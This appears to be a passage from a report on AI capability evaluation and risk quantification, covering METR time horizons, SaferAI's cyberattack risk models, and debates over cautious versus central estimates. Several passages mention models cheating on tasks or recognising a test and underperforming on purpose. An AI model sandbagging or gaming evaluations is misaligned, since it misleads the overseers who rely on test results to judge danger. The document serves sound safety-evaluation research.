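A trend chart should show central estimates at a single success level, from one version of the task suite and with one rule for handling cheating. Many errors then cancel out. For example, if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 131 days, an error of that size would shift when the trend reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

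The errors do not cancel if they grow with the length of the task, and METR has mostly not timed the longest tasks. The chart should also mark values above the ceiling as unreliable instead of plotting them as ordinary points. An 80% horizon stays within the suite's range for longer. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, so the 80% line can continue after the 50% line has reached the ceiling. However, the exact level of the 80% line depends more on the choice of curve.

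For a cautious safety judgement, the upper end of the 50% interval is the better starting point. METR did something close to this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave the range of 75 to 350 minutes first and put the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. The upper end, just under six hours, was still within the range that the suite covered reasonably well. The developer should then recalculate the upper end under other defensible choices, especially ones that would make the model look more capable, such as discarding the cheating runs.

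A developer can't use Mythos Preview's upper end of 55 hours to rule out a longer horizon, because the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The developer could truthfully say that the test had not ruled out a 40-hour horizon, but ruling out a 60-hour one would require longer tasks or a different kind of evidence, such as the direct study of research speed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

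## Combining results into a total estimate of risk

A success rate or a time horizon describes what a model can do, but a government planning its defences also wants to know how much harm would follow. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. A test score gives neither of these by itself, so analysts combine it with other estimates. For cyberattacks, the expected harm in a year is

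$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}.$$

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, that 3% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $500,000. That makes 30 successful attacks and $15 million of harm a year. Now suppose an AI model increases the number of groups by half, the attempts per group by a quarter, the success rate from 3% to 4%, and the damage per success by a tenth. The total nearly triples, to about $41 million, although the success rate, the factor closest to what a capability test measures, rises by only a third.

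In practice, analysts can only estimate a range for each of these numbers, and the total depends heavily on which figure they take from each range.

### Multiplying three uncertain factors

As an example, three independent factors might each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 1 in some convenient unit and a 5% chance of being above 5. The lognormal distribution suits quantities that can't be negative but could easily be several times higher or lower than the best guess. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \ln 5 / 1.645$, or about 0.98, and the factor's mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or about 1.6. The mean is above the median because a factor can be 5 or 10, but can never fall more than 1 below its median.

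| Calculation | Result | Position in the true distribution of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three medians | 1 | 50th percentile |
| Multiply the three means | 4.2 | The mean, at about the 80th percentile |
| Find the product's own 95th percentile | 16 | 95th percentile |
| Multiply the three 95th percentiles | 125 | 99.8th percentile |

Multiplying the medians gives the correct median here because the factors are lognormal, so their logarithms follow symmetrical bell curves and add up to the logarithm of the product. This doesn't work for most other distributions. The product is equally likely to be above or below 1, but it can be far above 1.

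The mean takes account of how large the high outcomes are. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, whatever the shape of their distributions, so three factors with a mean of 1.61 each give $1.61^3$, or about 4.2. About 80% of outcomes are below this figure, and the highest 5% of outcomes contribute more than half of it. An estimate of expected harm therefore depends mostly on the highest outcomes, which are the hardest for experts to judge.

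If three independent factors each follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 5, the 95th percentile of their product is about 16. The variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the logarithm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ and the 95th percentile is $5^{\sqrt{3}}$. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 125, which the product would exceed only about once in 460 cases. That figure is too high because independent errors partly cancel, and all three factors are rarely near the top of their ranges at once.

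Asking experts for the "most likely" value of each factor would produce a fifth answer from the same beliefs. That value, the mode, is about 0.38 for each factor, and multiplying the three modes gives 0.06, about a seventieth of the mean.

### Adding ten scenarios

To get a total across different kinds of attack, a developer has to add scenarios as well as multiply factors. Suppose there are ten independent scenarios, and the harm from each has the same distribution as before, with a median of 1, a mean of 1.6 and a 95th percentile of 5.

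The ten medians sum to 10, but the median total is about 15, and the total would be below 10 only about one time in eight. Each scenario has a 5% chance of exceeding 5, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. A typical year therefore includes some scenario that is much worse than its median. The sum of the medians generally differs from the median of the total, because a median does not reflect how bad the worse half of outcomes is.

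The mean of a total is the sum of the means, however skewed the scenarios are and whether or not they are related, so the expected total for the ten scenarios is 16. The 95th percentiles sum to 50, but the 95th percentile of the total is only about 28, because all ten scenarios would rarely go badly together.

### When the errors share a cause

These results assume that errors are independent across scenarios, which is often unrealistic. If evaluators failed to bring out a model's full hacking ability, perhaps because the model recognised the test and underperformed, the risk estimate for every scenario that uses the hacking score will be too low. Adding more of these scenarios would not average out the shared error.

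The table below uses the same factors and scenarios as before and changes only the correlation between their errors. In the middle row, the logarithms have a correlation of 0.5.

| Errors shared | Product of three: mean | Product of three: 95th percentile | Sum of ten: median | Sum of ten: mean | Sum of ten: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.2 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| Partly | 18 | 52 | 12 | 16 | 41 |
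| Entirely | 74 | 125 | 10 | 16 | 50 |

If the errors are entirely shared, multiplying or adding the 95th percentiles gives the correct 95th percentile for the product or sum. Anyone who rejects 125 as far too high is therefore assuming that the three errors are largely independent, and should defend that assumption. The mean of the sum is 16 however the scenarios are related, so it is the safest figure to calculate when that relationship is unknown. By contrast, the mean of the product rises from 4.2 when the errors are independent to 74 when they are entirely shared.

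### From a benchmark score to a chance of success

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed attempts to carry out such calculations. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined a single factor, the chance that a criminal group attacking a large American company would successfully create and deploy its malware. Professional forecasters put this chance at 25% without AI. Cybersecurity experts then estimated how it would change if the group had full access to an AI model of a given ability.

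The researchers defined the model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with the fastest human team's solving time listed for each. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to treat each as the hardest that the model could reliably solve. The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

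Those ranges don't show that the experts, who worked in two groups, disagreed by group. For the fourth puzzle, which took people about four hours, the three final estimates in the first group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both in the second were 33%. The mean of the five is 48%, which no expert gave. The first group thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to build real malware, which is messier work. With the other factors unchanged, the first group's view implies that AI multiplies the harm by 2.3 and the second group's by 1.3. A report that gave only the mean would omit the main finding, that experts disagree about what the benchmark measures.

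The sample was also small. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. Murray and colleagues call the second group's figures a "conservative lower bound", which means the figures lean toward understating the danger.

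### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario uses the four factors in the formula at the start of this section. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied the chances of completing each step given success at the previous one.

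They first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm without AI. Then they estimated each factor again for attackers with unrestricted access to AI at two levels of capability. One was the best AI available in October 2025, and the other was a hypothetical model that could reliably do every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws.

This takes a lot of expert time. A single ransomware scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert, and each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists.

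The method for combining the estimates follows good statistical practice. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains it. The software fits a distribution to each estimate, picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation), and the results form a distribution of total harm. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time accounts for an important shared cause of error, because someone who overestimates AI's effect on one factor may well overestimate it on the others.

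Murray and colleagues report the mean harm with AI as a multiple of the mean harm without it, along with the range that contains the middle half of the results. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm, most of all in amateur phishing. More capable AI increased it further. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase across the scenarios.

When the human experts assessed ransomware attacks on small companies, their mean was above the middle half of the results. Multiplying skewed factors tends to produce this, even though it looks like a mistake on a chart. In the example with three lognormal factors, the middle half of the outcomes runs from 0.3 to 3.1, and the mean is 4.2. A quarter of the results lie above the error bar, so a reader who mistook it for a confidence interval would badly underestimate the upper end.

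The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on the simulated experts, so the results for those eight are probably too low if the human experts are right.

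Two scenarios even showed AI reducing the expected harm: espionage by the most capable states, and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The study's formula for the mean of a quantity is

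$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}.$$

If an estimate of harm ranges from 0.5 to 19.5, with a most likely value of 1, the mean is 4. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, the mean falls to 1. The expected harm drops by three-quarters even though nobody has given a reason to think that attacks will be less damaging.

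The models assume that attackers get past all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up. The models also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success. A method that works more often should attract more criminals, so this pushes the expected total down. To save effort, the researchers didn't estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. AI's effect on one such step could raise the total by at most 18%, but on three steps by as much as 63%.

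Rare disasters are another gap. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, and Murray and colleagues accept that this probably underestimates the total risk if a few attacks do most of the damage. They also assume that the capability tests were accurate. They expect that if the risk models allowed for ability that the tests missed, this uncertainty would outweigh every other factor, because it would lower the estimates in all the scenarios at once.

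SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right. Comparisons are more reliable, particularly between scenarios that the same experts assessed. The work also makes disagreements easier to locate. In a small check of this, described in the companion paper, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The researchers also propose a more demanding test, publishing predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI help.

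The approach should extend to other dangers, though it has been tested less there. Murray and colleagues mention earlier work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical result, that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. There have been very few biological attacks from which to estimate the number of attackers or the harm, so those two factors could easily be more uncertain than anything a capability test measures.

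### Compounded conservatism

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the problem with using a cautious figure for every factor. If a risk is the product of several independent factors, multiplying their upper percentiles gives a higher percentile of the product than the analyst chose, and the gap can be substantial. With four lognormal factors like those in the example (SaferAI's formula also has four), the true 95th percentile of the product is 25. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 625, which the product would exceed about once in 2,000 cases.

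In environmental risk assessment, multiplying cautious bounds overstates the total dramatically in some cases and less noticeably in others, depending largely on whether one factor dominates. When one does, the overstatement may be too small to change many decisions. For example, if one factor has a 95th percentile of 5 and two others have 95th percentiles of 1.2, multiplying them gives 7.2, while the 95th percentile of the product is 5.1.

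Compounding also makes totals hard to compare, because the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the problem. Suppose two analysts have identical beliefs, but one estimates the number of attacks directly and the other multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. The first will use a 95th percentile of 9.7 attacks, while the second will multiply the 95th percentiles of the two factors and get 25. The more detailed analysis will report a higher risk without any additional evidence of danger.

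Optimistic inputs also compound. The 5th percentile of each factor in the original example is 0.2. Multiplying three of those gives 0.008, but the true 5th percentile of the product is 0.06. If an analyst understates each of three factors by half, the total will be one-eighth of what it should be. This is a realistic danger for AI because many published test results are lower bounds on ability. An analyst who enters a lower bound into a risk model as a central estimate has made an optimistic choice, perhaps without noticing.

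Mixing high and low percentiles doesn't solve the problem. Two factors at their 95th percentile and one at its 5th multiply to 5, which is at about the 83rd percentile of the product. The input percentiles alone don't determine that position, and with different spreads the same mixture could fall above or below the median.

Some of the apparent excess in a compounded estimate may also be useful protection, because experts' ranges can be too narrow. If experts put the 95th percentile of each of the three factors at 5 when it is really 10, the product's 95th percentile is 54 instead of 16, and the 125 obtained by multiplying the experts' upper bounds is at about the 98th percentile. Such overconfidence is a good reason to widen the ranges but a weaker reason to multiply upper bounds, because the extra caution from multiplying depends on the number of factors rather than on how overconfident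 the experts are.

### Choosing the cautious figure once

The best rule is to use the full distribution of every factor throughout the calculation and choose a cautious figure only from the distribution of the total. For example, a developer with one success in ten runs could put the Bayesian distribution of the success rate into the risk model. With a uniform prior, this distribution has a mean of about 17% and allows for much higher and lower rates. The developer shouldn't put in a single figure, whether 10% or the upper bound of 45%. If it used 45% and then reported the 95th percentile of the total, it would be allowing for the same small sample twice.

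Each round of the simulation then draws one value for every factor, multiplies the factors within each scenario and adds up the scenarios. If something affects several scenarios, the simulation has to draw it once per round and apply it to all of them. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that better elicitation would double the odds of success. In the opening example, doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 3% to about 5.8% and the harm from $15 million to about $29 million. The simulation should use the higher rate in 40% of its rounds, in every scenario that depends on the hacking score. The expected harm would be about $21 million. In the rounds with the higher rate, harm would rise in all of those scenarios together, as it would if the tests had missed something.

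The developer can read the median, mean and 95th percentile directly from the simulated totals. In the three-factor example, these are 1, 4.2 and 16. The mean is the right figure for comparing expected harm with the cost of a safeguard. The 95th percentile suits decisions that call for more caution, and it means the same thing however many factors are combined.

A distribution of estimated harm can describe variability, uncertainty or both. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guiding principles for Monte Carlo analysis cover both. In a cyber model, variability means that some attacks do more damage than others, and uncertainty means that nobody knows the average damage. SaferAI's simulations cover only uncertainty, so their 95th percentile is a cautious estimate of the average annual harm, and the harm in a particular bad year could be much greater.

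Multiplying upper bounds still has one good use, as a quick check before anyone builds a simulation. If even 125 would be harmless, and the three bounds are believable, the analyst can stop there. If 125 would be a disaster, the analyst can conclude only that the risk needs a proper calculation.

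## Whether the reported figure should be optimistic, central or cautious

An evaluator who has a full distribution of possible success rates still has to choose which figure to put first, and many readers will remember only that one. The right choice depends on how much worse it is to understate a model's dangerous ability than to overstate it.

### Turning costs into a percentile

Suppose that understating the ability costs $a$ for each percentage point of error, and overstating it costs $b$. Raising the reported figure by a point saves $a$ if the true value is higher and wastes $b$ if it is lower. The evaluator should keep raising the figure until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

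$$a\,(1-F(x)) = b\,F(x), \quad \text{so} \quad F(x) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the true value is at or below the reported figure $x$. If both errors cost the same, the best figure is the median. If understating is 19 times as costly, it is the 95th percentile. For one success in ten runs, with a uniform prior, the rule gives:

| Cost of understating to cost of overstating | Best percentile | Success rate to report |
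|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 25th | 9% |
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 15% |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 23% |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 31% |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 36% |

The median is above the measured 10% because of the uniform prior.

The rule also shows what a choice of percentile implies. Anyone who reports a 95th percentile is acting as if understatement were 19 times as bad as overstatement, and anyone who reports a median is acting as if the two were equally bad. Finkel made this point about estimates of cancer risk in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989).

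The harm from an error may also grow faster than the error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that the mean is the best figure if the harm grows with the square of the error, so that doubling the error quadruples the harm. For the ten runs, the mean is 17%.

Gneiting also shows what can go wrong when nobody specifies which figure to report. In a simulation of a volatile asset, one forecaster knew how the values arose and always forecast the true mean. Another always forecast 0.05, far below the average value. The second forecaster had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because forecasting the median minimizes that error, and the values were so skewed that the median was less than half the mean.

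An evaluator asked for a "best estimate" has to guess what that means. A request for the 95th percentile is clearer, and the developer can check the answers later, because over many evaluations the true value should exceed the reported figure about 5% of the time.

### When the decision is yes or no

Often a developer only has to decide whether to add safeguards. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous. Going without safeguards has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and adding them has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, so the developer should act when

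$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the developer should act when the chance is above 5%. After one success in ten runs, the uniform prior gives an 11% chance that the true success rate is above the hypothetical policy's 30% threshold. The developer should therefore add safeguards if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, even though the model is probably below the threshold.

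Banks make the same kind of decision when they approve or refuse card payments. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. With the costs in Elkan's example, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only if the chance is above about 15%.

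Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Safeguards cost money even when the model is dangerous, so the cost of a miss is the harm they would have prevented minus what they would have cost. If safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 5%. If they would prevent only $50 million of harm, the developer should act when the chance is above 10%.

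### Why people disagree about the costs

Both rules assume that someone can estimate how much harm each kind of error would do and that the probabilities are trustworthy. The harm from an attack on one company is fairly easy to estimate, but two experts' estimates for an engineered pandemic might differ by a factor of 1,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act on a 0.1% chance of danger. Hardly any evaluator can be 99.9% sure that a test missed nothing, so if the estimated harm is high enough, the developer would restrict the model whatever the result, and testing would be pointless.

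False alarms can also do serious harm. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a developer withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws, criminals may exploit flaws that defenders would have fixed with it.

The harm from errors also falls on different people. Suppose that each point of understatement harms the public by 18 units and the developer by 1, while each point of overstatement harms only the developer, by 1 unit. Reporting the 95th percentile would best serve the public interest because it minimizes total expected harm, but a developer that counts only the harm to itself would report the median.

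### The case for claiming only what the model did

If an evaluator reports only what a model did, other people can check the claim. A speculative claim may frighten the public, give criminals ideas, or make the developer's product look more impressive than it is. It can also lead to restrictions on legitimate users, such as security teams.

An optimistic figure is also the most persuasive basis for raising an alarm. If a model has already broken into a hardened network in every completed run, a sceptic can question whether the test was realistic but can't dismiss the result as a worst-case assumption. When even the lower bound is above the danger threshold, evaluators don't need to argue about how much ability the test missed.

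The same figure is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. In Bova and colleagues' formula for the highest danger level that tests detect, a constant sensitivity of $k$ makes the estimate fall short of the true level by about $1/k$ on average. Readers could correct for a constant shortfall if they knew its size. But Bova and colleagues warn that the shortfall can grow as models advance, unless evaluators keep improving the tests for the most dangerous abilities. An optimistic figure could then look steady while the model's true ability rose.

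### The case for an unslanted estimate

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that scientists should estimate risks as accurately as they can and leave officials to decide how much risk to accept. In one of their examples, one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure, and a second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Judged by its upper bound, the second looks ten times as dangerous as the first. But its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, so someone who chose the first chemical to be cautious would face twice the expected risk of cancer.

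Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report several estimates with a probability for each, and officials to base most decisions on the mean. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 2 in 100,000. A society that dreads cancer more than other causes of death can give cancer deaths more weight in its policies without exaggerating how likely they are.

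This approach also keeps a developer from mistaking a 95th percentile for a central estimate and adding a second safety margin to it. However, someone still has to choose which central estimate to report. In Finkel's example of a skewed distribution, the median is 10, the mean is 36.5 and the most likely value is 0.75. A scientist could call any of these central, but Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument supports only the mean. Their division of labour also requires one party to report the evidence and another to decide how cautious to be. An outside body such as AISI can leave that decision to others, but a developer that tests its own model does both jobs.

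### The case for caution

The main argument for caution is that some misses are irreversible. A developer can later release a model it wrongly delayed, but it can't take back weights it wrongly published. A false alarm does less harm if it can be corrected. Suppose that a miss would do 40 units of harm and permanently withholding a safe model would do 10. The developer should withhold the model if the chance of danger is above 20%. If delaying a safe model by three months for more tests would do only 1 unit of harm, and the tests would reliably reveal any danger, the developer should delay when the chance is above about 2.4%.

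Tests also tend to underestimate ability more often than they overestimate it, so an estimate that looks central may be optimistic. Finkel compares cautious assumptions in cancer research to an engineer's safety margin, which protects against failures that nobody has identified or measured. If an estimate still omits such failures, removing the margin can make it less accurate.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should account for abilities the tests failed to bring out, improvements after testing, and the chance that users will get around the safeguards. They find that developers often omit this margin. They also find no specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates so that readers can use them without overlooking the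 uncertainty.

The case for reporting a cautious bound is strongest when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Even then, no percentile is obviously cautious enough, and an evaluator can always imagine a worse case. A cautious bound can mislead when used to track progress over time or to decide which of two risks deserves more money, because it may depend more on how little the evaluator knows than on how dangerous the model is.

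### Can evaluators leave the cost of errors to others?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether scientists can report evidence without judging how bad a mistake would be. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would demand more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

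In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. No single standard of proof would suit every use, since the evidence that a vaccine is safe might be good enough to give it to animals but not to children. Similarly, the evidence about an AI model might justify giving it to a hundred vetted security firms but not publishing its weights.

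Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, added that scientists make such judgements long before they write their conclusions. In research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of a miss. METR faced a similar choice in deciding how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs.

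*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their findings until they are beyond reasonable doubt. They can report a range, say only that something is possible, or state what follows from a particular assumption. METR did something like this when it published a separate time horizon for each way of treating runs in which the model cheated.

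Jeffrey's and Betz's replies work well when most of the uncertainty comes from having few runs. An evaluator can report an 11% chance that the success rate is above 30%, along with the prior, and two developers who disagree about how bad a mistake would be can both use that figure.

The replies work less well if the model may have underperformed on purpose. Jeffrey's approach requires a probability, but two honest evaluators might put it at 2% and 30%, with little evidence for either. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act above 10%, so the decision would depend on which evaluator it asked. Even Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that for some steps in estimating cancer risk, nobody can judge the probabilities objectively. They suggest asking several experts for subjective estimates, but that would only show how much the experts disagree.

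Following Betz, the evaluator could say that the model completed 20% of the tasks and that nobody knows whether it was trying. That would be accurate, but the developer still has to make a decision and may treat 20% as the estimate. It would be more useful to add that the rate would be 33% if the model's true odds of success were double those in the test. But the evaluator has to choose which assumptions to include, and leaving out an alarming one makes the evaluation more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

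Evaluators therefore need a default for cases where the evidence can't settle which assumption to use. In 1983, a committee of the US National Academies made no general recommendation for such cases, but noted that it may be appropriate to choose the assumptions that give the highest estimate of risk. This is reasonable when missing a dangerous capability would cause irreversible harm, provided the evaluator announces the default before testing and reports how much it changed the result.

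### What happened with cancer estimates

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a "plausible upper bound" on the cancer risk from each chemical it assessed. It usually had data only from animals given very large doses, so it had to extrapolate to the much smaller doses that people receive. It used the steepest slope at low doses compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that this typically made the estimate two or three times as high as the best-fitting curve would have, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude. The EPA also used data from the most sensitive animals tested and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.

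Nichols and Zeckhauser's strongest objection was that this caution was uneven. If every estimate were ten times too high, officials could still tell which risks were worst. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and the EPA overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials will regulate the wrong one more strictly.

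Two risks can be ranked wrongly when one estimate is more cautious than the other, as nearly happened when the EPA reduced the lead in petrol in 1985. Critics worried that petrol would then contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA based its benzene estimate on workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual outdoor concentration, but its lead estimate counted only effects documented at or near current levels of exposure, so the comparison made benzene look worse than it should have. The EPA went ahead partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it compared an upper bound on biological risk with a lower bound on hacking ability and concluded that biology was the greater danger.

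Finkel defended upper bounds partly because they can be more stable than best estimates. In one example, two laboratories ran the same animal test and their results differed by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk at a low dose differed by a factor of about 170, but the upper bounds differed by only 25%. The effect is milder in small AI tests. If a model succeeds once in ten runs instead of never, its measured success rate rises from zero to 10%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound rises from 26% to 39%. But upper bounds aren't always more stable. When METR changed its task suite, its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 moved much further than its central estimate.

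Finkel also questioned whether new research had shown the old estimates to be too high. In 1987, the EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of about nine. It relied on a model from industry researchers that used 46 biological quantities, each set at a best estimate. Other scientists then let all 46 vary within plausible ranges. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel concluded from their results that the EPA should have raised its original estimate by a factor of 1.5 if it still wanted a 95th percentile.

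Some assumptions that were meant to be cautious understated the risk. Many people thought that drawing a straight line from high doses to low ones would overstate it. For vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, a line based on high-dose data gave a risk estimate nine times lower than one based on low-dose data, because the body's ability to turn the chemical into its harmful form reaches a limit at high doses. AI evaluators can make the same kind of error if they assume that a best-of-ten score is cautious even when each attempt gets too few tokens.

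Finkel accepted that cautious rules can discourage research, which is one of the strongest arguments against them. If a regulator always uses the study with the highest estimate, a company has no reason to pay for another study, because the new one can only raise the official figure or leave it unchanged. A policy based on the highest score anyone ever gets from an AI model would discourage further testing in the same way. A confidence bound instead encourages a developer that believes its model is safe to test more, because more runs will usually lower the bound.

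The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to see a range of estimates with probabilities. Finkel wanted to replace single figures with the full uncertainty, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be, though he admitted that this would be expensive, sometimes hard to explain, and open to subtle manipulation. Changing practice has been difficult. The Cato Institute complained that federal risk assessments mixed policy judgements with science, and the Mercatus Center (2012) repeated the complaint decades after the debate began.

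The comparison with AI is weakest for the worst outcomes. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought attitudes to large catastrophes mostly irrelevant to their subject, because most environmental carcinogens cause relatively few cancers, scattered across the population. A dangerous AI capability, however, might contribute to a single disaster. Nichols and Zeckhauser also doubted that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, so they might still favour using the mean. But the mean would then depend heavily on rare outcomes for which there is almost no data. AI models also change much faster than chemicals, which leaves evaluators less time to correct their estimates.

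### What happened with nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators relaxed fixed pessimistic assumptions without giving up caution. Rules from 1974 required power companies to show that, if a large pipe broke, a reactor's emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The rules also prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculation, such as adding 20% to the standard figure for the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown.

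Years of experiments then showed that actual temperatures would be much lower than these calculations suggested. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to allow realistic models instead, as long as companies calculated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In its guidance, the Commission accepted 95% as high enough. Companies could still use the old method.

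One common way to meet the newer standard is to run the computer model 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and report the highest temperature. That temperature has a 95% chance of being above the 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 results fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The same calculation gives the 5% upper bound on the success rate of an AI model that fails 59 runs in a row.

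The Commission thus applied caution to the final result instead of the inputs, which avoids stacking one cautious assumption on another. It could do so because experiments had tested the models of how water, steam and metal behave in an accident. AI evaluators have no comparable evidence about how much harm follows from a given test score, and AI models, unlike reactors, may recognise a test and behave differently. Evaluators could sensibly follow the nuclear example by keeping a fixed safety margin for the ability their tests miss until they have measured that shortfall on many models, and then replacing the margin with the measured uncertainty.

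### Alarms that nobody believes

Nichols and Zeckhauser warned that officials who know that risk estimates are inflated will start to discount them. Such discounting is unfair to honest evaluators. If readers halve every figure because most evaluators double theirs, they will take an accurate figure to mean half the real risk.

Even a well-judged cautious policy will produce many false alarms. Suppose that each of 20 models has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 19. Adding safeguards to all 20 models would produce 18 false alarms on average, or 18 units of harm. Adding none would produce two misses on average, or 38 units of harm, so the safeguards are worth having even though most of them will be unnecessary.

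It is best for evaluators to say "we think there is a 10% chance that this model is dangerous" instead of "this model is dangerous". If they give that estimate for each of 20 models and about two turn out to be dangerous, the estimates were well calibrated. Checking this may be hard, because successful safeguards prevent the harm that would have revealed the danger. Evaluators can get some evidence by retesting the models later with better tools.

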